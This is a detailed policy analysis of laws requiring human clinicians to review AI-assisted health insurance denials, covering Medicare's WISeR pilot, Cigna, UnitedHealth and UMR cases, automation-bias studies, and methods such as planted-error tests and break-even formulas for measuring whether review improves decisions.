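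Requests and appeals had not clearly surged by 2024. KFF found that requests per Medicare Advantage member fell from 1.8 to 1.7 that year, and that total requests rose because enrollment grew. The share of denials appealed was higher than in 2019, when it was 7.5 percent, but had barely changed since 2023. AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about 2026.

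More appeals would also correct some wrong denials. Insurers reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that people appealed in 2024, some because the denial was wrong and others because the original request lacked documents. If AI made sure the original request was complete, it would prevent appeals over missing documents and save reviewers time.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The best public test of these pressures is a federal pilot in traditional, government-run Medicare, which had required prior authorization for only a few services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It covers 13 services that the administration considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic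 wounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect 6.4 million people.

Courthouse News lists six technology companies that handle the requests: Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), which invited companies to apply, lets software approve a request by itself but requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. A doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

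A doctor may also skip the prior authorization request, treat the patient and send in the bill, which the company then reviews before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says a clinician will review every one of these claims, including those the company ends up approving. If many doctors skipped prior authorization, the companies would therefore need far more reviewers.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20 percent according to EFF. To calculate the payment for a refused request, CMS takes the average Medicare has paid for the service in that region and subtracts a discount for refusals its existing contractors would have made anyway. It then applies the company's rate and a quality adjustment. If the average is $1,000, the discount 3 percent and the rate 20 percent, the company earns $194 before the quality adjustment for a refusal that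 isn't overturned. It earns nothing for an approval, and it bears the cost of processing both.

CMS limits this incentive in several ways. It pays once per patient and service within a set period, however many times the doctor resubmits. It pays nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or appeal overturns, and it audits the companies' decisions. But records EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5 to 10 percent, or at most about $19 in this example. Appeals may not deter refusals much either. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of those appeals, so appeals overturned fewer than 2 percent of denials. Resubmissions probably matter more, since they are easier and take up the company's time.

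By June, doctors and patients in the pilot states were reporting serious problems. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets an injection for back pain every quarter. He drove to Oklahoma City, learned there that he now needed approval, and had to make the five-hour round trip again. Earlier in the year, the University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for similar injections. In Tulsa, the radiologist James Webb reported payment delays of six to eight weeks on claims that Medicare should pay within 15 days.

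Doctors also reported denials that contradicted the patient's file. One doctor in Arizona requested an injection in the neck and received a denial about the middle of the back. Webb recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial gave numbness as the reason. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details, but the companies have not confirmed this. Jeremy Friese, the chief executive of Humata, said he had not heard of any such errors. Whatever caused the errors, a clinician should have reviewed each denial before it went out, and any clinician reading the request should catch an error about which part of the spine the doctor meant to treat.

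Abe Sutton, director of the CMS center that runs the pilot, replied that the program "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care." He said the payment backlogs "are currently being resolved" and that the agency would use providers' feedback to help them understand the process. He did not specifically address the suspected AI errors. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the delays "unacceptable" in testimony to Congress, according to the Miami Herald.

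### How much of the delay came from human review

A patient waiting three weeks cannot tell whether a clinician has yet to review her file or a computer has failed to send the answer. The distinction matters to legislators because removing the human reviewer would shorten only the first kind of delay. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters CMS sent to four of the companies, and these allow a partial answer.

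In Ohio, much of the trouble came from the program itself. Innovaccer's online portal was due on January 5 and, after an extension, was still not working on February 5. Records released to EFF show that about a month before the launch, the company told CMS that its software would not be ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Yet in March a provider complained of waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that lets a clinic schedule a procedure and get paid. If Innovaccer was still approving everything when that request arrived, no clinician had to review it before it was answered.

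Arizona's problems look similar. CMS learned in February that Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. The company blamed a compressed start and said the faults "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process." That explanation suits Zyter, but the missing letters and late payments both involve steps that come after the clinical decision.

In New Jersey, CMS found 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three days. The letter reporting this backlog does not establish whether clinicians had already decided the cases, so it is unclear whether their review caused the delay. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes.

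Human review is a more plausible bottleneck in Washington State. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Clinicians therefore had to review more than half of its decisions, over five times the share in the worked example. CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of denials and its blank or incomplete letters. In an April survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

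Even so, the review took a modest amount of labor. Two of the companies together refused just over 20,000 requests in those three months. Nine full-time reviewers could have handled them at 10 minutes each, or 27 at 30 minutes each. Resubmissions and telephone discussions would add to the work, perhaps considerably. But the companies could afford to meet the requirement, so if clinicians were the bottleneck, the companies had probably hired too few of them or had the wrong specialties available.

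To settle the question, CMS could require each company to record when a request arrived, when it was complete, when the software finished, when a clinician opened and decided it, and when the answer went out. CMS's invitation to applicants lists the total time to a decision as a measure, but not the time between these steps. A state that writes a mandate could require these records from the start with little extra work, since the software already processes every step.

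Some of the delay would remain even if decisions were instant, because prior authorization requires staff to collect records, upload them and rebook appointments whether a doctor or a computer decides. Before 2026, Curry's clinic did not have to ask anyone for approval.

As of early December, the pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but the Senate declined in July to take up a resolution to repeal it.

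### Ways to relieve the load

Automatic approval reduces reviewers' work the most and raises the fewest legal problems. When Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts tested an AI tool on hip and knee procedures, the tool could process 88 percent of requests in real time. Humata's figure for WISeR is also 88 percent, but Tahir reports that it applies only to cases in which the clinical data support approval. An insurer that used this figure to plan staffing would hire too few people, because it leaves out the requests that software cannot approve and a clinician must review. Automatic approval also gives up the chance to stop unnecessary care, and a company under pressure to meet its deadlines may loosen the software's criteria so that fewer cases go to human reviewers.

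An insurer can go further and exempt doctors from prior authorization if it nearly always approves their requests, a practice called "gold carding." CMS was considering this for WISeR, with an approval threshold of 90 percent. Exempt doctors and their patients no longer wait for approval, and reviewers no longer handle cases that rarely needed them. But the insurer also stops checking the requests it would have rejected, up to 10 percent at that threshold, and could miss changes in a doctor's habits after the exemption. CMS would therefore review claims periodically and withdraw exemptions where warranted. Massachusetts has more broadly barred prior authorization for many in-network services, including some that insurers usually approved.

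Triage by risk keeps a human reviewer on every case but gives the riskier cases more time. Suppose the insurer's 100,000 cases include 20,000 that look difficult or dangerous. Reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of those and 5 minutes on each of the others, and the total would still be 16,667 hours. This is probably the best use of a fixed staff, if the insurer can identify the difficult cases. If the software does the sorting, its most confident mistakes will get only five minutes of review. An insurer can reduce that danger by sorting on facts outside the software's judgment, such as how badly a wrong denial would hurt the patient, or by moving a few randomly chosen routine cases into the longer review.

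Reviewing only a sample of denials would save the most labor, but it would leave the other patients with no human decision, and the mandates do not allow it.

The remaining choice is how specialized the reviewers should be. Generalists can share one queue, so a case goes to whoever is free. With 12 reviewers at 93 percent load, the standard model for a shared queue gives an average of about 18 minutes from arrival to decision. If each of the 12 instead handles a separate specialty with its own queue, the average rises to 135 minutes for the same number of cases. In practice the specialist queues would do worse, because a specialty with one reviewer has none when that person is on leave. A standard request that arrives on the first day of a two-week absence would miss every federal deadline except the marketplace's 15 days.

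Generalist reviewers are faster and cheaper than specialists, but more likely to miss the software's unusual errors. Nebraska compromises by reserving specialists in the matching field for appeals. WISeR's compromise is similar, and CMS gives a board-certified orthopedic surgeon as its example of who should review a resubmitted request for knee surgery.

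## Testing whether the review is real or a formality

An insurer can employ enough clinicians to satisfy a mandate and still get almost no review from them. The best-documented example predates the state laws on AI, and the insurer denies that its software was AI.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, built a system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis," that listed common tests and treatments and the diagnoses that would justify paying for each. When a doctor billed for a listed item without a matching diagnosis, the software marked the claim for denial as medically unnecessary, and a Cigna medical director signed the denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, drew on internal records and interviews with former staff. It found that Cigna's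 doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of physician time. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours. A doctor who spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing cases has 250 hours in two months, so one doctor could have signed every denial in that time, but spending ten minutes on each would have required 200 doctors. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each claim by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

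One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that showed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. The medical director who signed the denial signed about 60,000 denials in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered the case individually and still got it wrong, so more time per case would not have been enough.

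Cigna replied that the news coverage was full of errors. It described PXDX as simple code-matching that covered only about 50 low-cost services and checked claims after the patient had received treatment. It said the system paid 94 percent of those claims automatically and that PXDX denials made up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* also includes Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviewed each mismatched claim, in batches of no more than 50. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by Cigna and patients who are suing it, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no figure of its own.

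Most of this reply concerns how much harm PXDX could do, and Cigna has a point there, since a denied bill for a blood test is less serious than a denied operation. But the 94 percent are claims that no doctor needed to see. For the rest, Cigna says in its filing that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim." It does not mention the patient's medical record. If the list is right, checking codes may produce the right answer nearly every time, but then the list determines the decision and the doctor only signs it.

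No court has ruled on whether such a signature is enough. According to the filing, the federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let two others continue. One alleges that Cigna breached its duties to plan members under ERISA, the federal benefits law. The other relies on California's older rule that only a licensed professional may deny care on medical grounds, so it may settle whether signing a batch counts as making a decision. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the patients ask by October 29 to sue on behalf of a class and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

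### What the UnitedHealth case has and has not established

The plaintiffs' main allegation against UnitedHealth is that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors to end coverage for patients in nursing facilities. Reporting on the case also describes pressure on staff to follow the algorithm's predictions. The tool comes from a subsidiary, naviHealth. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

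The evidence about staff incentives is more specific than the plaintiffs' claim of a 90 percent error rate, which rests only on appealed denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites internal documents, reported by the health news outlet STAT, that set a target for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's projection. Potter, a critic of the industry, adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours, though a target for the average stay would leave more room in individual cases.

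UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it "a guide" to the help a patient may need and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

The court has not decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law preempted them. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order* (2026), issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians, and how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff. The order expressly leaves open whether the tool makes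 coverage determinations.

The order also cites an investigation by Senate committee staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase alone doesn't show whether doctors reviewed the files, because doctors who read every file but applied a stricter standard could have produced the same result. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

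### Denials with no reviewer at all

UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, runs self-funded plans for employers. The US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that from August 2015 to August 2018, UMR denied every claim for a urine drug screening, telling patients the test was not medically necessary. It allegedly made an exception for emergency rooms only after finding that appeals overturned 98 percent of those denials. For about 371 plans, UMR also compared emergency room claims with a list of diagnosis codes. If no code matched, it denied the claim without considering anything else, although the law required it to ask whether an ordinary person with those symptoms would have thought it was an emergency.

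According to the complaint, UMR made another change in October 2019. It kept denying most drug screenings, but its notices now gave missing medical records as the reason. Most of the new state laws would not require a clinician to review a denial for missing records.

UMR settled for at least $20.25 million, and a judge signed the order on March 19, 2025, according to Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). The company stopped using both procedures. A footnote in the US Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) states that UMR's consent does not mean it agrees with everything the department wrote, so the allegations remain unproven.

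### Why careful people stop checking

Conscientious reviewers with no target to meet also miss errors. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a crossover study, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans, both with and without an AI's help. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent with the AI, but automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the remaining errors.

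Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites that last figure as a failure that European AI law anticipates but cannot prevent. The figure is a share of the errors, not of all scans. Clinicians were wrong on 3.6 percent of scans with the AI, so automation bias affected about 1.6 percent of all readings. They still did much better with the tool than without it. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's answer in the cases where it was most likely to mislead would remove about 42 percent of the bias.

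Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

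Training does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. One group received the chatbot's ordinary recommendations and scored 84.9 percent on average. The other group received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3 percent. This task resembles utilization review more than reading a scan does, because the physicians were judging a written argument about a patient.

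Errors were common in both experiments with planted mistakes, and people find rare errors harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The searchers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A claims reviewer who handles 50 recommendations a day will see about one wrong one daily if the software errs 2 percent of the time. If the software improves to one error in a thousand, the reviewer will see one about every four working weeks. The reviewer therefore gets less practice at finding mistakes, and has less reason to expect them, as the software improves.

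Time pressure adds to this, because reviewers who reject a recommendation have to read the file and usually write down a reason. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had handled, according to ProPublica. A target like the one reported at naviHealth goes further because it gives employees a reason to agree even after they notice a mistake. Nebraska's ban on paying reviewers by the volume of denials would not clearly cover such a target, which rewards agreement with a prediction rather than the number of denials.

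Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize a problem and have enough control to act on it. An organization that makes people responsible without giving them that control creates an "illusion of human control."

### Green's and Price's objections

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies, by assuming people can, make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt. An agency or vendor can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. On this view, a mandate that produces only nominal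 review is worse than useless, because it removes the pressure to fix or reject the tool.

Insurers' public statements give Green's argument some support. Cigna's chief executive assured Congress that the company never uses AI for a denial. Because Cigna does not count PXDX as AI, that assurance would hold even for 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and patients cannot learn from it whether the denials were right.

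Green would make institutions, not individual overseers, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it.

The remedy fits insurers less well than government agencies because the public does not approve an insurer's software, though a state regulator could do so on the public's behalf. The lawsuits also suggest a reply to Green's first point. Much of the Cigna and UnitedHealth litigation survives because a statute or a contract promised patients a human decision. The plaintiffs can argue that they did not get one, without first proving that the software was wrong about each of them. A mandate can therefore help patients in court even when reviewers do not follow it. But someone has to prove that failure,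 and the two suits are already about three years old.

Nicholson Price, a law professor who writes about medical AI, developed a related criticism with Rebecca Crootof and Margot Kaminski in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They argue that lawmakers notice something algorithms do badly, assume that people do it well, and add a person to the process. But the person and the algorithm together form a new system with its own ways of failing, such as the loss of attention that the experiments found. They want lawmakers to decide first what the person is for, which might be to correct errors, explain the decision, treat the patient with respect, slow the process down or simply be someone to blame. Lawmakers should then regulate the whole arrangement, including the person's training, time and authority.

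Besides lacking training in judging software, clinicians who review coverage have never examined the patient, unlike the treating doctor. They therefore usually work from the same records as the software and have little information of their own to contradict it with.

One objection to Price's approach is that an insurance department may not have the staff to regulate screens, workloads and training, whereas it can easily check that a doctor signed a denial. Another is that the review may have purposes besides catching errors. In California, a treating doctor can telephone the reviewer, which helps even if the reviewer rarely finds a mistake. Still, legislators defended these laws mainly by describing errors that a doctor would catch, such as the pneumonia model sending asthma patients home, so it is reasonable to test whether doctors catch them.

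### What ordinary records can reveal

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. Very short times are strong evidence that the review is a formality, since nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Long times prove little, because a file can sit open while the reviewer does something else, and a legal minimum would encourage reviewers to leave files open. A regulator should ask which documents the reviewer opened and request the full distribution of times, because an average of ten minutes could come from a few files that took an hour and many that took seconds.

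The override rate is the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects. If reviewers agree with 98 percent of the software's recommendations to deny, the override rate is 2 percent, which could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. In each row of the table, the reviewer rejects 200 of 10,000 recommendations to deny, and all 200 of those recommendations are wrong.

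| Recommendations that are wrong | Share of the wrong ones the reviewer catches | Agreement | Wrong denials that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| 400 | 50% | 98% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 98% | 800 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 98% | 1,800 |

Reality is messier, because reviewers also reject some recommendations that were right, which is a false override. The general relation is:

Override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false override rate)

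The insurer observes only the left-hand side, which depends on three unknown quantities. Requiring a minimum override rate would not help, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. A sudden change is more informative. If agreement rises from 90 to 98 percent in a month with no change to the software, the reviewers or their working conditions have probably changed.

Reversals on appeal provide evidence from real patients' cases and a second opinion, but they come late and from a small, unusual group. ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. With so few appeals, a regulator shouldn't take a low number of reversals as a sign that all is well. A high reversal rate is only a reason to investigate, because some reversals rest on new records. If the complaint is right, appeals did expose a problem at UMR, but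 the company took three years to act on it. External appeals deserve more weight than internal ones, as van Terheyden's case suggests.

An audit of agreements doesn't depend on who appeals. The auditor draws a random sample of cases in which the reviewer accepted a recommendation to deny, and independent specialists decide them again from the full record, without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. If they find no wrong denials among 300 cases, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. If they find nine, it is around 3 percent. At 30 minutes a case, 300 cases take 150 hours of specialist time, or double that if two specialists read each file to guard against one person's idiosyncrasies.

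The audit measures how many wrong denials got past the reviewer, but not whether the reviewer was paying attention. If the software is almost never wrong, a doctor who signs without looking will easily pass the audit. The doctor's inattention would show up only when the software began to fail, perhaps after a faulty update, and by then patients would be receiving wrong denials.

### Planting errors

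A regulator can measure attention directly by giving reviewers recommendations that it already knows are wrong. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. For coverage decisions, the seeded-error test could work like this:

1. A panel of specialists picks closed cases in which the care was clearly necessary and agrees on the right answer.
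2. The tester writes a recommendation to deny each one, in the software's usual format, with a plausible but mistaken reason.
3. The tester mixes these files into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which files they are.
4. The system intercepts the reviewer's decision, so that no letter about a planted case reaches a patient or doctor.
5. The tester counts how many planted errors the reviewers reject. A set of planted recommendations that are correct gives the false override rate.

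An attentive reviewer and an inattentive one can both show 98 percent agreement on ordinary cases, but their results on this test will be very different. The test directly measures the table's second column, because the tester knows how many of the planted recommendations are wrong.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors. Chance could move the result by about 10 points either way, so the true detection rate is likely between 30 and 50 percent. That is precise enough to reject an insurer's claim that its doctors catch nearly everything, but not to rank individual doctors. A doctor who catches four of ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent, so an insurer would have to combine many months of results before judging that doctor.

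The result also helps to interpret the override rate. If reviewers reject 2 percent of ordinary recommendations, catch 40 percent of errors and never reject a correct recommendation, then about 5 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong. Out of every 10,000 recommendations, that means 500 errors, of which 300 reach patients. If the reviewers wrongly reject 1 percent of correct recommendations, the estimate falls to about 256 errors, of which 154 reach patients, so the tester needs to plant correct recommendations too. Both estimates assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

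That assumption is the weakest part of the test. An insurer that designed its own test could plant errors as obvious as a knee operation denied for lack of a shoulder X-ray, then report that its doctors caught 95 percent of them. The test should include some obvious errors, because the WISeR pilot drew complaints about denials that named the wrong part of the spine. It should also include subtle ones, such as a summary that leaves out notes from another hospital or applies a rule that suits most patients but not this one. The tester should report the detection rate for each kind. An outside body should design the cases and keep them secret. Texas and Nebraska already let regulators audit an insurer's automated system, but an insurer could argue that this power does not extend to testing its physicians.

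If one file in ten contains a planted error, reviewers will become more alert than they are on an ordinary day, and the test will overstate how well they normally perform. An insurer that sends 100,000 cases a year to its clinicians could plant one error in every 200 files and still have 500 results a year. At ten minutes each, those files would take 83 hours of reviewers' time, which is little compared with a yearly workload of 16,667 hours. Some extra alertness would be welcome if it lasted, since reviewers who expect planted errors may also catch more real ones.

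A regulator could then use the test to compare review procedures, such as having reviewers form an opinion before or after they see the software's answer. An insurer could try each procedure with 100 planted errors. If reviewers caught 40 when they saw the answer first and 60 when they formed an opinion first, chance probably wouldn't explain the difference. The effect on overall accuracy would also depend on how many correct answers the reviewers overturned.

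More capable software makes the test harder to design. The specialists can still design it without being better than the software in general, because they can choose old cases in which the right answer eventually became clear. But they can plant only the kinds of mistakes they can imagine. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of those might still miss a kind of error that no specialist has seen before, and so might specialists auditing the same file.

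## Measuring whether the reviewer improves the decision

A reviewer who catches half of the software's errors can still leave patients worse off than the software alone, because she may also overturn correct recommendations. A test that mixes planted errors with correct recommendations can measure how often she does each. Whether she helps overall also depends on how accurate the software is.

### When review raises accuracy

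Let *a* be the software's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let *d* be the correct-override rate, the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. Let *f* be the false-override rate, the share of its right recommendations that she replaces with a wrong answer. The decisions that end up right are the right recommendations she leaves alone plus the wrong ones she fixes:

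Final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review raises accuracy only if she fixes more recommendations than she spoils, so (1 − a)d must be larger than af. Solving for *a* gives the condition:

a < d ÷ (d + f)

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the software's errors and changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Her break-even point is a software accuracy of 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91 percent. The table shows the effect of her review on 10,000 recommendations at four levels of software accuracy.

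| Software's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the software improves, she has fewer errors to fix and more chances to override a correct recommendation. At 95 percent accuracy, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she helps only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99 percent, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

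If a doctor signs everything, *d* and *f* are both zero, and the final decisions are as accurate as the software's. Above the break-even point, a doctor who signs without reading therefore produces more accurate decisions than one who reads every file and acts on her own opinion.

The relevant accuracy is the software's accuracy on the cases that reach the reviewer. Suppose the software is right on 97 percent of 10,000 requests and wrong on 300. If 200 of those errors are among its 1,000 recommendations to deny, it is only 80 percent accurate on the cases a clinician must review. The reviewer in the table would raise that to 86 percent. An insurer therefore could not cite the 97 percent figure to show that review is pointless.

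When the only options are approval and denial, a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation also corrects it. In diagnosis, she may reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one, so *d* can be lower than the share of errors she notices.

A regulator can apply the condition without knowing any of the three rates, because the condition only compares the number of good overrides with the number of bad ones. Specialists could audit a random sample of overrides, just as they would audit agreements. If more than half of the overrides were right, review raised accuracy. In the 95 percent row of the table, 250 of 725 overrides were right, or 34 percent. A sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points and take 100 hours of specialist time at 30 minutes a case. But if the software is also more accurate than the specialists, the specialists will sometimes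 side with the reviewer when she was wrong. Cases in which the patient's later course showed who was right are safer to use.

### Counting harm instead of errors

The formula weights all mistakes equally, which makes little sense for a law that covers only denials. Upholding a wrong denial leaves a patient without care she needs, while overturning a correct one makes the insurer pay for unneeded care.

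Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override. At 95 percent accuracy, the reviewer's 250 corrections prevent 2,500 units of harm and her 475 false overrides cause 475, so review is worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. If *H* is the harm of a missed error divided by the harm of a false override, the break-even point becomes Hd ÷ (Hd + f). When *H* is ten, that point is about 99 percent, and review passes the override test if more than one override in eleven is right.

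The benefits of review must also cover the cost of the reviewer's time. If an unneeded approval costs $1,000 and ten minutes of a physician's time costs $25, the break-even point falls from 99 percent to about 98.5 percent. Any harm from delay would lower it further.

The factor of ten is an assumption, and it should vary with the service. For a blood test that most patients could pay for themselves, the two mistakes may be about equally bad. For a cancer drug, a wrong denial may be hundreds of times worse. For a risky back operation of doubtful benefit, a wrong approval may harm the patient more than a wrong denial, and the ratio would then fall below one. An insurer pays for false overrides but does not bear the patient's loss of health, so it has reason to choose a low ratio. It would be better for a regulator to set the ratios, at least for broad groups of services. At 95 percent accuracy,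 the reviewer in the table is worth having if the ratio is above 1.9.

### The argument that doctors make AI worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that much of medicine is approaching the break-even point for human review. They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they argue, putting a human "in (or on) the loop" to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians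 start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. When people complained about these interests, Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replied that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He also thought it quite possible that doctors who override AI make outcomes worse.

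The authors' interests are a good reason to look at how they chose their evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on a trial of GPT-4, which is also obsolete. This is partly defensible, because if models keep improving, an old model's win probably still holds for current models, whereas its loss is weak evidence about them.

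The authors attribute bad overrides to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after being told that it is more accurate. Medical Economics gives their figure that about 75 percent of studies on the subject found this tendency, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion raises *f*. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to the software, lowers *d*, and so does anything that makes an override burdensome for the doctor. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To override the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and the patient suffers if the tool was right. The same reviewer can distrust the software on some cases and defer to it on others.

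### Is AI alone better than doctors alone?

The argument holds only if AI is better than doctors. Some of the strongest evidence that it is comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026), which used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department, at three points in their care. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians scored the lists and could hardly ever tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often the lists from the model and from each physician included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

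| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in nine more cases than the better physician. By admission, its lead over that physician had shrunk to two cases. Insurance reviewers usually work from a fuller record than a triage nurse has, so the software's advantage over them might be smaller. But o1 dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

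The experiment compared o1 with the physicians but never had the physicians review its answers. If the better physician had replaced o1's triage diagnosis with her own every time, accuracy would have fallen from 67 to 55 percent. She could have improved on o1 only by recognizing the cases in which her own answer was better.

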